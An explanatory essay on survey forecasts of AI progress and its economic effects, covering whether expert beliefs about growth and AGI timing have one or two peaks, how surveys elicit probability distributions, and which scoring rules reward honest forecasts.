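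The survey described three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take up to five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios cover only capabilities, and respondents were told that regulation or slow adoption might delay their use.

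Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, and economists on average gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Respondents then forecast several economic measures, including the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), first unconditionally and then under each scenario. They gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, but only a median for the slow and moderate ones.

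The table shows the median answer for each quantile of annual GDP growth in the five years before 2050:

| Group | Unconditional: 10% | 50% | 90% | Rapid scenario: 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% |

Economists' median for the rapid scenario is only one percentage point above their unconditional median. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001. So the typical economist thinks that AI surpassing people at most tasks would return growth to its 1990s rate. Even the typical AI expert thinks there is less than a 10% chance of 15% growth in that scenario.

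Karger and colleagues also worked out where the uncertainty comes from. They fitted a bell curve to each person's quantiles and treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario, whose mean and variance they deduced from the other answers. They then divided the total variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
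| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to the variance between scenarios, about 5% of the total. If the scenarios have probabilities p and 1 − p, and their average growth rates differ by d, the variance between them is

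p(1 − p)d²

In Murray's example, with the weights and spreads used earlier, the variance between the two worlds is 0.54 × 0.46 × 13² ≈ 42, or 91% of a total variance of about 46. Karger and colleagues constructed a similar case with two imaginary forecasters, one of whom gives a 40% chance to 8% growth and a 60% chance to 2% growth. In that case the share is 89%. Real economists' beliefs are very different from both examples.

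By the same formula, the variance between the economists' scenarios for 2030 implies that average growth is only about 1 percentage point higher under rapid progress than under slow or moderate progress. The standard deviations are 2.0 points for the rapid scenario and 1.4 points for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Two bell curves this wide and this close together have a single peak, whatever their weights. The same is true for 2050, when the averages are about 1.4 points apart and the standard deviations are 2.7 and 2.0 points.

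Economists may now think rapid progress is more likely. When LEAP asked similar questions in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. But the median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 4.0%, only half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. More weight on the rapid scenario would therefore only move the single peak slightly and widen it.

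There are three reasons to be careful with this result. Fitting a bell curve to three quantiles may hide two peaks within a scenario. The calculation also excludes people whose rapid scenario was too likely, or too different from their overall forecast, to fit within the overall spread they gave. This removed about 7% of the economists for growth in 2030 and 16% for 2050. People who expect two very different worlds are more likely to fail this check, so the exclusions may have removed some two-peaked beliefs. Finally, the pooled curves count growth above 10% as 10%, which would move a peak at 15% closer to the rest.

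The scenarios are also less useful for dividing up beliefs about 2050, because they describe AI in 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 under all three scenarios, though at different times. Someone could firmly believe that the 2050 economy will be one of two kinds and still give similar forecasts under each scenario. The 2030 result is therefore stronger evidence against two peaks than the 2050 result. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

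### People who do expect separate outcomes

Some of the written explanations describe beliefs that have two peaks. One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and entered −100% as the low quantile for growth. The high quantile was 20%, to represent "material utopia for all". A superforecaster gave a 40% chance of human extinction if AGI is developed, thought AGI more likely than not by 2050, and also entered −100%. Hardly any plausible future lies between the end of the economy and a moderate recession, so each of these people has a small, separate peak at the bottom of the scale, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

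This belief differs from Murray's example, which contrasts ordinary growth with very fast growth. Here, the outcomes are far apart because there may be no economy left to measure. The selected explanations do not show how common the belief is, but the medians in the table suggest that most respondents either do not share it or did not include it in their growth forecasts.

Forecasts of the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, also show signs of camps. Karger and colleagues separated respondents who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress from those who expected less. Among superforecasters, the median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 30% in the high-growth group and 59% in the other. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 25% to 36% in the first group and from 54% to 61% in the second.

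Few superforecasters' answers seem to lie in the 40s, and the overall median of about 55% doesn't reveal the lower group. But that group has only ten people, and the other has 22. Economists' forecasts split less clearly, with group medians of 47% and 58%, and among AI experts the two groups overlap heavily. The forecasts also assume rapid progress, which most respondents think unlikely, so the split would be much weaker in their unconditional beliefs.

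### Why there might be two regimes

Even if most people's forecasts have one peak, perhaps they should have two. Some economic theories imply that growth either stays roughly as it is or changes completely. As Karger and colleagues explain, a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek describes models in which AI automates both production and research. A larger economy can then build more machines, which produce more ideas, which make the economy larger. Human labor normally limits this process because the number of workers does not rise with output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

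Feedback does not automatically leave a gap in the middle, however. In the simplest model of this kind, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, and the time it takes to rise from g₁ to g₂ is

1/g₁ − 1/g₂ years

In this model, economic growth takes 25 years to rise from 2% to 4%, and another 17 years to reach 12%. A forecaster who believed the model but did not know when the process would start would give growth near 8% a substantial probability. They would give it little probability only if the economy passed through the middle range very quickly.

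80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes how the change might happen that fast. AI is best at coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, which have much in common with AI research. If it helped researchers enough, it could start a feedback loop that produces three to five years of algorithmic progress in less than a year. Widespread automation might then trigger explosive economic growth. This argument supports a sudden jump in what AI can do, but growth would jump too only if the economy absorbed the new abilities quickly.

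Another argument for two regimes concerns dates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in computing power is the key to AI progress, and that algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers use more of it. If so, AGI is most likely to arrive while computing power is growing very fast. If limits on money, electricity or chips slow that growth around 2030, AGI would arrive either before the slowdown or, quite possibly, much later.

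The belief that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer naturally produces one peak and a long tail, not two peaks. Suppose that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 2% chance in each year after that. The probability that it arrives by the end of 2030 is then 48%. The chance that it arrives in a particular year falls from about 9% for 2030 to about 1% for 2031, then declines slowly for decades. A second peak would require something to raise the yearly chance again, such as an expected breakthrough in the 2040s.

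The median in this example is early 2033. The forecaster gives that year only a 1% chance, even though the curve has no second peak. Murray's warning about medians can therefore apply to a belief with the shape Ord describes, if the curve reaches 50% soon after the early peak.

### The case for a gradual change

Many economists in the survey expected the effects of AI to spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that firms have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. One noted that the typical manufacturing company took fifty years to switch to electricity. (This was the same economist who entered −100% and 20% for 2050, so a belief in slow adoption can coexist with a belief in extreme outcomes.)

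Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will limit the speed of its effects more than its abilities will. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

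If they are right, different industries would change at different times, and the whole economy could spend years growing at rates between the old one and a much faster one. That would fill the gap between the two peaks in forecasts of growth. It is a weaker objection to two peaks in forecasts of when a particular AI system will exist, because a laboratory can build such a system long before most firms have reorganized around it.

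The idea of two peaks is also common in discussions of how good or bad the future will be. An undated personal essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, describes a simplified story in which humanity either learns to control a powerful AI and gets something close to utopia, or fails and dies out. The value of the future would then be near 100% or near 0% of what is possible. The essay gives much more probability to the middle, on the grounds that AI may become powerful gradually, leaving society time to adapt, and may be superhuman in only some fields. It adds that people and AIs may trade and compromise, as different groups do today.

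Those are reasons to doubt that only two outcomes are possible, but the essay is one person's view and gives no numbers. It also doesn't rule out extinction. Someone could accept a wide range of ordinary futures and still have a separate peak at zero, like the two respondents who entered −100%.

### How firmly this is known

The survey evidence suggests that Murray's choice between 2% and 15% does not describe what economists typically believe. Their growth forecasts for 2030 have one broad peak, which is the best-supported finding on the subject. Their forecasts for 2050 probably do too, though a minority expect either catastrophe or very fast growth. AI experts disagree more. For 2050 under rapid progress, a quarter of them had a median growth forecast of 3.1% or less, and a quarter had one of 10% or more. Quartiles alone cannot show whether these experts fall into separate camps.

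Most of the probability curves that individuals have published for when advanced AI will arrive have one early peak and a long tail. AI researchers' answers do form two clusters when they are asked whether machines will be able to take over every occupation by 2080 or 2100. This is good evidence that researchers disagree deeply about those deadlines, but much weaker evidence that their expected dates fall into two groups.

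*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that survey answers about AI depend heavily on how the question is framed, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Without a track record, it is hard to judge whether experts' beliefs are accurate, but framing matters more here because it makes it hard to tell what they believe. If a change of wording can move a typical answer by decades, it can also create or hide a second peak in the answers.

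## How can a survey draw out a whole distribution?

ESPAI asks half of its respondents for dates and the other half for probabilities. The first group gives the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event, and the second gives the chance that it will happen by set years, for example 10, 20 and 50 years from the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the 2023 round, reports that respondents were assigned to the two forms at random. The two groups should therefore hold much the same beliefs, so a large gap between their answers must come from the form of the question.

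Adamczewski lists the median answers to each question:

| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Last fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

(The last fixed year for HLMI is 40 instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the survey team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

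People who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically put a 50% chance at 20 years. People who gave probabilities typically put only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. They also reached 10% later, at 10 years instead of 5. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each group, the 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave dates and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities.

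The two groups' FAOL answers are closer than they look. The group asked for years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while the group asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years. But the first group reaches 10% at 40 years, so the two forms differ by only ten years at that point. The fixed-years form cannot give a median date for the typical respondent because its last question stops at 50 years, long before that person expects full automation to be likely.

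The gap also appears for nearer milestones. In the fixed-years form, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities form, about 85% of respondents put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a 2019 survey, where fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than fixed years did. In a model that also included respondents' demographics, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

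Nobody knows which form of the question comes closer to what people believe, and Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years when the definition is held constant. That is slightly less than the 17-year gap for HLMI in 2023, and both are large compared with the differences between forecasters that make news.

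### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the two milestones is larger still. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents put the point when machines can take over every occupation (FAOL) more than sixty years after the point when they can do every task (HLMI). Both definitions include instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also take over every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

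Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences in the surrounding questions. Only people asked about HLMI are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about FAOL first consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also think of occupations as more physical than tasks, or start thinking about adoption despite the instruction.

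The fixed-probability answers count against disruption as the main cause. If respondents saw, say, a 20% chance that a disaster would stop AI research for good, their 10% date would hardly move, becoming the 12.5% date of a forecast that ignored disasters. Their 90% date would become "never". But the typical FAOL answers are later than the HLMI answers by 35 years at 10% and by 50 years at both 50% and 90%. A large shift at all three probabilities fits better with people picturing a harder task. Thinking of a specific job that seems almost impossible to automate could easily have that effect, though the survey did not test it.

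### What three dates leave open

Suppose that, at the start of 2027, a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive either very soon or after a long delay. They spread half of the probability evenly from 2027 to 2032, and the other half evenly from 2054 to 2074. The early half adds 10 percentage points a year, so the 10% date is 2028. The late half adds 2.5 points a year, so the 90% date is 2070. Between 2032 and 2054 the cumulative probability stays at 50%. Any year in that stretch is a correct median, so the forecaster might write 2040.

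A survey team that receives 2028, 2040 and 2070 will probably picture an early peak with a long tail, and a smooth curve of that kind fits the answers perfectly well. But a curve with one peak must put at least 29% of its probability between 2032 and 2054, where this forecaster expects nothing. The reason is that 40% of the probability lies between 2040 and 2070. If the curve is falling throughout those thirty years, the first fourteen must hold at least 14/30 of the 40%, or about 19%. The density in 2040 must also be at least 40/30, or 1.3% a year. The eight years before 2040 are higher up the same slope, so they add at least another 11%. (If the peak comes later than 2032, the total only rises.)

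Two more questions would show that this forecaster's distribution has more than one peak. The forecaster's 40% and 60% dates are 2031 and 2058, 27 years apart, but on any one-peaked curve through the same three answers they could be at most 15 years apart.

The fixed-years form would also reveal this gap. For 10, 20 and 40 years, the forecaster would answer 50%, 50% and 82.5%, and the repeated 50% means that they put no probability between 2037 and 2047. But this depends on luck, because a gap from 2038 to 2046 would fall between two of the set years and produce no repeated answer.

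### Fitting a curve to three points

Even so, survey teams need to turn three points into a full curve to combine answers given as dates with answers given as probabilities. Without a curve, they also can't easily compare survey rounds, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year each time.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma curves begin at zero, have at most one peak and trail off to the right. They have two parameters, a scale that stretches the curve in time and a shape that sets the ratios between its quantiles. Matching the ratio of a respondent's 50% date to their 10% date fixes the shape. That also fixes the ratio of the 90% date to the 50% date, even if the respondent's own answers give a different ratio.

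A gamma curve fitted to a survey's median dates for 10% and 50% probability sometimes comes close to its median date for 90%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the first two medians are 5 and 20 years, and the curve through them puts the 90% date at 52 or 53 years, close to the actual median of 50. The fit is worse for full automation of labor (FAOL), whose medians of 40, 70 and 100 years are evenly spaced. A gamma curve always has a longer gap between its 50% and 90% dates than between its 10% and 50% dates, so the curve through the first two FAOL medians puts the third at about 112 years.

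The fit is much worse for the forecaster who is split between 2027–2032 and 2054–2074. One member of the gamma family, an exponential distribution, has a median of 2040 and a 90% date very close to 2070. Its error for 2028 looks small, at 5% instead of 10%, but it puts 53% of the probability between 2032 and 2054.

When a curve has to miss at least one answer, the result depends on how the fitting method weighs the misses. ESPAI's analysts minimized the squared error

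Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave and p̂ᵢ is the curve's probability for the same date. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fits badly, this method tends to match two answers closely and abandon the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. That is how a researcher's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98%.

By squared error, that mistake is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%, since both are off by ten percentage points. In terms of odds, though, the researcher's 9 to 1 became roughly 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski therefore recommends minimizing the log loss:

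−Σ[pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

Reporting 99.98% when the true probability is 90% raises the expected log loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as reporting 60% when the true probability is 50%.

Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. Changing the method hardly affects the combined forecast, so the problem matters mainly for learning what individuals think. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. But these curves take a simple, smooth shape between the points, so they would still fill in a gap that the respondent never mentioned.

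ESPAI respondents typed in numbers and never saw the curves that analysts later drew for them. Showing each person their curve and letting them correct it would catch some of these errors. The torn forecaster, for example, would presumably object to a curve that put more than half of the probability in years they had ruled out.

Some respondents also misread the boxes. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, although the chance that something has already arrived cannot fall over time. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the three deadlines marked out separate periods. Grace and colleagues removed these answers.

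### Formats that can show two peaks

Those seven people may have been answering a different kind of question, which divides the possible outcomes into ranges, or bins, and asks for the probability of each, which must total 100%. The LEAP question about AI's impact on Nate Silver's scale works this way. A panelist who expects either a modest effect or an enormous one can give high probabilities to Levels 7 and 10 and low ones to the levels between.

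Bins also show which outcome each person thinks is most likely, which three quantiles do not. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53% between the first and eighth waves. The mean level rose by only 0.20, so the mean alone would have barely shown this change.

How useful bins are depends on where the survey team puts the edges. With one bin for 2032 to 2054, the torn forecaster would enter 0% and the gap would be obvious. With edges at 2040 and 2070, the same person would enter 50%, 40% and 10%, which contain no more information than the median and the 90% date. Narrow bins avoid this, but they take longer to fill in, and someone who sees ten boxes may feel they should put some probability in each.

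Respondents also need to be able to divide their probability among the bins. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants chose a single range for when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% of the 123 answers were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". These percentages show how the participants differed from one another. A participant who was unsure whether it would take 20 years or never happen had to pick one answer, so the results don't record that doubt.

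Metaculus instead gives forecasters sliders to build a curve from several components, each with its own center, width and weight, as in the mixture formula. The torn forecaster could put a narrow component around 2029 and a wider one around 2064, and give them equal weight. But forecasters have to think of adding a second component, and someone in a hurry can leave the curve with just one.

A survey can instead start with scenarios, as Karger and colleagues did, and ask how likely each one is and what would happen in it. This suits people who think about separate possible futures. In the earlier growth example, the forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 1.6%, 2.7% and 17.3%, which suggest slow growth with a long upper tail. Scenario questions would directly reveal the clusters around 2% and 15%.

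Asking for a median under each scenario would reveal a forecaster's separate clusters of outcomes only if the scenarios match the division in the forecaster's mind. Someone might expect growth to depend on whether governments restrict AI, while the survey's scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes. Each scenario would then contain both of that person's clusters, and a single median for each would hide them.

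The simplest division is between "it happens" and "it doesn't". Older surveys handled the second possibility awkwardly. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human jobs, and let them tick "never" instead of giving a year. On the 90% question, 28 people (16.5% of respondents) ticked "never", and the published averages leave them out. If the published median of 2075 also leaves them out, it is too early a date for the whole group. Placing the 28 after everyone who gave a year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

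ESPAI has no such box, but some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. The analysts replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years. When there are only a few such answers, this replacement doesn't affect the median, but it greatly inflates the mean. The mean 90% date for HLMI is about 457,000 years away, while the median is 50 years away.

LEAP's two-part question about AGI handles this better because it lets respondents who doubt AGI will happen say so in the first part and still give meaningful dates in the second.

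### Making the parts agree with the whole

Asking for scenarios and for an overall forecast gives people a chance to contradict themselves. If the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap, their probabilities must satisfy

P(X ≤ x) = Σ pₛ · P(X ≤ x | s)

for every value x, where pₛ is the probability of scenario s. The overall chance of growth below 4%, for example, must equal the average of the chances within the scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

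Means follow the same rule, so the weighted average of the conditional means equals the unconditional mean. Medians don't follow this rule. In the growth example, the conditional medians are 2% and 15%, and their weighted average is 8%, but the overall median is 2.7%. A survey team that treated this difference as an error would be asking a consistent forecaster to change a correct answer.

The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians. At any point below the lowest, every scenario has accumulated less than half of its probability, so the overall total is also below half. The same argument applies in reverse above the highest.

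Karger and colleagues used both ideas. In one check, they averaged each person's conditional medians and compared the result with the overall median, assuming that means and medians are roughly equal. They allowed an error of up to five times the overall median, so even the forecaster in the growth example would pass. They also applied the range rule. If an expert's overall median fell outside the range of their conditional medians, the team asked the expert to reconsider, and dropped the expert's forecasts for that outcome if the problem remained.

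These checks use only medians, so they can miss contradictions elsewhere in the distribution. For example, a respondent might give rapid AI progress a 30% chance and predict median growth of 8% in that case, but put the 90th percentile for growth overall at 4%. The first two answers imply at least a 15% chance of growth of 8% or more, while the third allows at most a 10% chance of growth above 4%. The overall median could still fall within the range the checks allow.

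The survey team also asked experts about answers that were logically possible but unusual, such as forecasts that moved in the opposite direction from those of more than 85% of participants. Experts could keep these answers, but being told that an answer is unusual may push people toward the typical one. Economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% after the revisions and exclusions. A change that small could not have hidden a common belief in explosive growth, though the process might have made a few individual forecasts less extreme.

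### Intervals that are too narrow

A person's survey answers can form a coherent distribution that is still too confident. An 80% interval should contain the truth about four times in five, but psychologists have found for decades that people's intervals tend to be too narrow and contain it less often. To counter this, expert surveys often ask for the low and high values before the best guess, so that the best guess doesn't pull them toward it.

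ESPAI's differing answers to similar questions suggest that its intervals have this problem. The typical 80% interval for FAOL runs from 40 to 100 years, yet the typical 50% date for HLMI, which should be at least as hard to achieve, is 20 years away. A modest change in the question moves the central answer far outside the range that people called 80% likely. Their intervals evidently leave out uncertainty about how they would have answered a differently worded question.

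Actual events are a better test, but so far most of the evidence concerns medians. In 2023, ESPAI's combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years. About three years later, OpenAI published its solution to one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar case. The median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, although later sets may be harder.

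In the eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, three days before the survey closed.

Half of all events should arrive before a forecaster's median date, so one early arrival doesn't by itself show overconfidence. The test is whether outcomes fall outside the range between the forecaster's 10% and 90% points more than one time in five. Many misses can share a single cause. If AI in general advances faster than people expected, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and long software tasks will all be wrong together, and those three misses will be little more evidence of overconfidence than one. The 2023 survey collected three points per person on each of 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to replicating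 a machine learning paper. As AI systems achieve these tasks, researchers will be able to count how many arrived outside the ranges that respondents gave.

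## Which scoring rules reward an honest distribution?

Counting how often outcomes fall inside people's 80% intervals is a weak test by itself. A forecaster could pass it by giving four milestones out of five a range from today to the year 3000, and giving the fifth a single day they think is very unlikely. To distinguish useful forecasts from ones like these, a survey team needs a scoring rule, a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The choice of formula matters when a forecaster's belief has two peaks, because some formulas give the best expected grade to a date the forecaster thinks is impossible.

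### Scores for a single number

Suppose a forecaster reports the number x and the outcome turns out to be y. Three common scores, all with lower values for better forecasts, are:

- squared error: (x − y)²
- absolute error: |x − y|
- pinball loss at level α: α(y − x) if y is at least x, and (1 − α)(x − y) if y is below x

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) works out which number a forecaster should report to get the best expected score under each scoring formula. For squared error, it is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, because the expected score equals the variance of that distribution plus the squared distance between the reported number and the mean.

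Under absolute error, the best date to report is the median. Moving the reported date one year later adds a year of error in the futures where the event has already happened and removes a year in the others, so it lowers the expected error until the two groups are equally likely. Pinball loss works the same way but weights the two kinds of error differently. Each year of delay adds 1 − α to the loss in the futures where the event has already happened and subtracts α in the rest, so the expected loss is lowest at the date by which the event has probability α. If α = 0.1, the best report is the 10% quantile.

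Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive in either 2028 or 2060 and thinks the two dates equally likely. The table gives the expected score for three possible reports. It includes two more scores from Gneiting's paper: absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, and relative error, |x − y|/x. For both, dates are counted in years from 2026.

| Reported date | Absolute error | Squared error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
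|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16 years | 512 | 47% | 800% |
| 2044 | 16 years | 256 | 424% | 89% |
| 2060 | 16 years | 512 | 800% | 47% |

Under absolute error, every date from 2028 to 2060 has the same expected error. A report of 2030 will be wrong by 2 years or by 30, and a report of 2044 will be wrong by 16 either way. Expected squared error is lowest at 2044, even though the forecaster knows that date will be wrong. Expected absolute percentage error is lowest at 2028, and expected relative error is lowest at 2060. Expected pinball loss is minimized by 2028 for any α below a half and by 2060 for any α above it.

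So the same belief can lead a forecaster to report 2028, 2044 or 2060, depending on a formula they may never have seen. Gneiting cites Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that people who ask for a "best prediction" rarely say what "best" means. Some forecasters may give a mean, others a median or a mode, and a reader cannot tell which.

Grading single-number forecasts with a convenient formula can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and won easily on absolute percentage error. The optimist won on relative error. A forecaster who had the statistician's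 knowledge and knew that absolute error would decide the contest could report the median instead of the mean, which lowered the average absolute error to 0.86.

Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring formula beforehand or asking them for a specific statistic and grading it with a formula suited to that statistic. ESPAI and LEAP ask for specific quantiles, so pinball loss would be a fair way to grade their date forecasts.

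### Why nothing rewards the most likely date

Statisticians call a statistic elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting it. The mean and all quantiles are elicitable. The mode is elicitable only when the possible outcomes are separate items, such as calendar years. A forecaster who gets no penalty for naming the right year and the same penalty for any wrong year does best by naming the year they think most likely.

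This score fails when dates are continuous, because the chance of naming the exact instant is zero and every report gets a 1. The statistician Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no other formula works either. His proof uses curves with a very tall, very thin spike, which can hold so little probability that no outcome ever lands in it.

Few real beliefs contain such spikes, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) showed in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that the problem remains for smooth curves with a single peak. If probability is spread almost evenly from 2028 to 2060, with a slight bump at 2035, a scoring rule for the mode must give 2035 a better expected score than 2050. If the bump is at 2050 instead, the rule must favor 2050. As the bump shrinks to nothing, both beliefs approach the same even spread, so the two reports must have equal expected scores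 under it. Repeating the argument for other intervals shows that the score cannot depend on the reported date.

Some statistics that can't be scored directly can be calculated from others that can. For the variance, a survey can ask for the mean and the mean of the square, score both, and calculate the variance from them. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) prove in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that this is impossible for the mode within the usual class of scoreable statistics. However many of these statistics a survey collects, two beliefs can agree on all of them and still have different modes. The result holds even if every belief is a mixture of bell curves, as in the growth example.

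The nearest substitute is the modal interval, the interval of a chosen length that holds the most probability. Forecasters report its midpoint and receive a penalty of 0 if the outcome falls inside the interval and 1 if it falls outside. According to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020), this is essentially the only scoring rule that works for modal intervals.

The chosen interval length can change the answer. In the growth example with a 54% weight on slow growth, the best interval 2 points wide is centered on 2%. The best interval 12 points wide runs from about 1% to 13%, because that range covers nearly all of the slow curve and the lower part of the fast one. Its midpoint is about 7%, a growth rate the forecaster considers very unlikely. Very short intervals are safer in theory but hard to estimate from data. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation by Heinrich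 with two peaks of unequal height. Heinrich tried six interval lengths, and with each one the estimated midpoint was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials.

Brehmer and Gneiting also examine the ordinary 80% interval. The standard score for it, due to Winkler, is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. (For other coverage levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside.) Counting the width removes the incentive to give enormous ranges. In the two-date example, the interval 2028–2060 always scores 32, while a forecaster who claimed to be certain of 2044 would score 160. But the interval would also score 32 if AGI arrived in 2044, so a forecaster gains nothing by knowing that AGI won't arrive between the two dates.

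### Scores for a whole distribution

A score can show whether a forecaster knows about the gap only if it also grades the distribution inside the interval. The score should be proper too, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

A natural-looking formula can fail this requirement. Suppose a forecasting site awards points equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The forecaster in the growth example, who believes slow growth has a 54% chance and fast growth 46%, would expect 0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 0.50 points for reporting those probabilities. Reporting 100% for slow growth would raise the expected score to 0.54, so the formula rewards the forecaster for hiding the second peak.

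scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, defines the two proper scores that forecasters most often use for dates and quantities. In the version where lower is better, the log score is

−ln f(y)

where f(y) is the forecast density at the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here F is the cumulative curve, 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the event has happened by x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast. The left-hand side treats every date as a deadline, computes the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened by that date (the Brier score), and adds up these scores over all dates.

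In the two-date example, the honest forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived by any deadline between 2028 and 2060. The Brier score for 50% is 0.25 whether the event happens or not, and the deadlines cover 32 years, so the CRPS is 32 × 0.25 = 8 years. The formula on the right gives the same answer. A random draw from the forecast is on average 16 years from the outcome, and two random draws are on average 16 years apart. The formula subtracts half the second average from the first, so the score is 16 − 8 = 8 years.

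If the forecaster instead spreads the probability evenly over 2028–2060, a random draw is still on average 16 years from either possible outcome. Two draws are only 10.7 years apart on average, and half of that distance is subtracted, so the score is 16 − 5.3 ≈ 10.7 years. A single date counts as a distribution with no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, an expected 16 years for any date in the range. CRPS therefore favors the honest forecast, but its score is only 2.7 years better than that of a forecast that treats the dates in between as equally likely.

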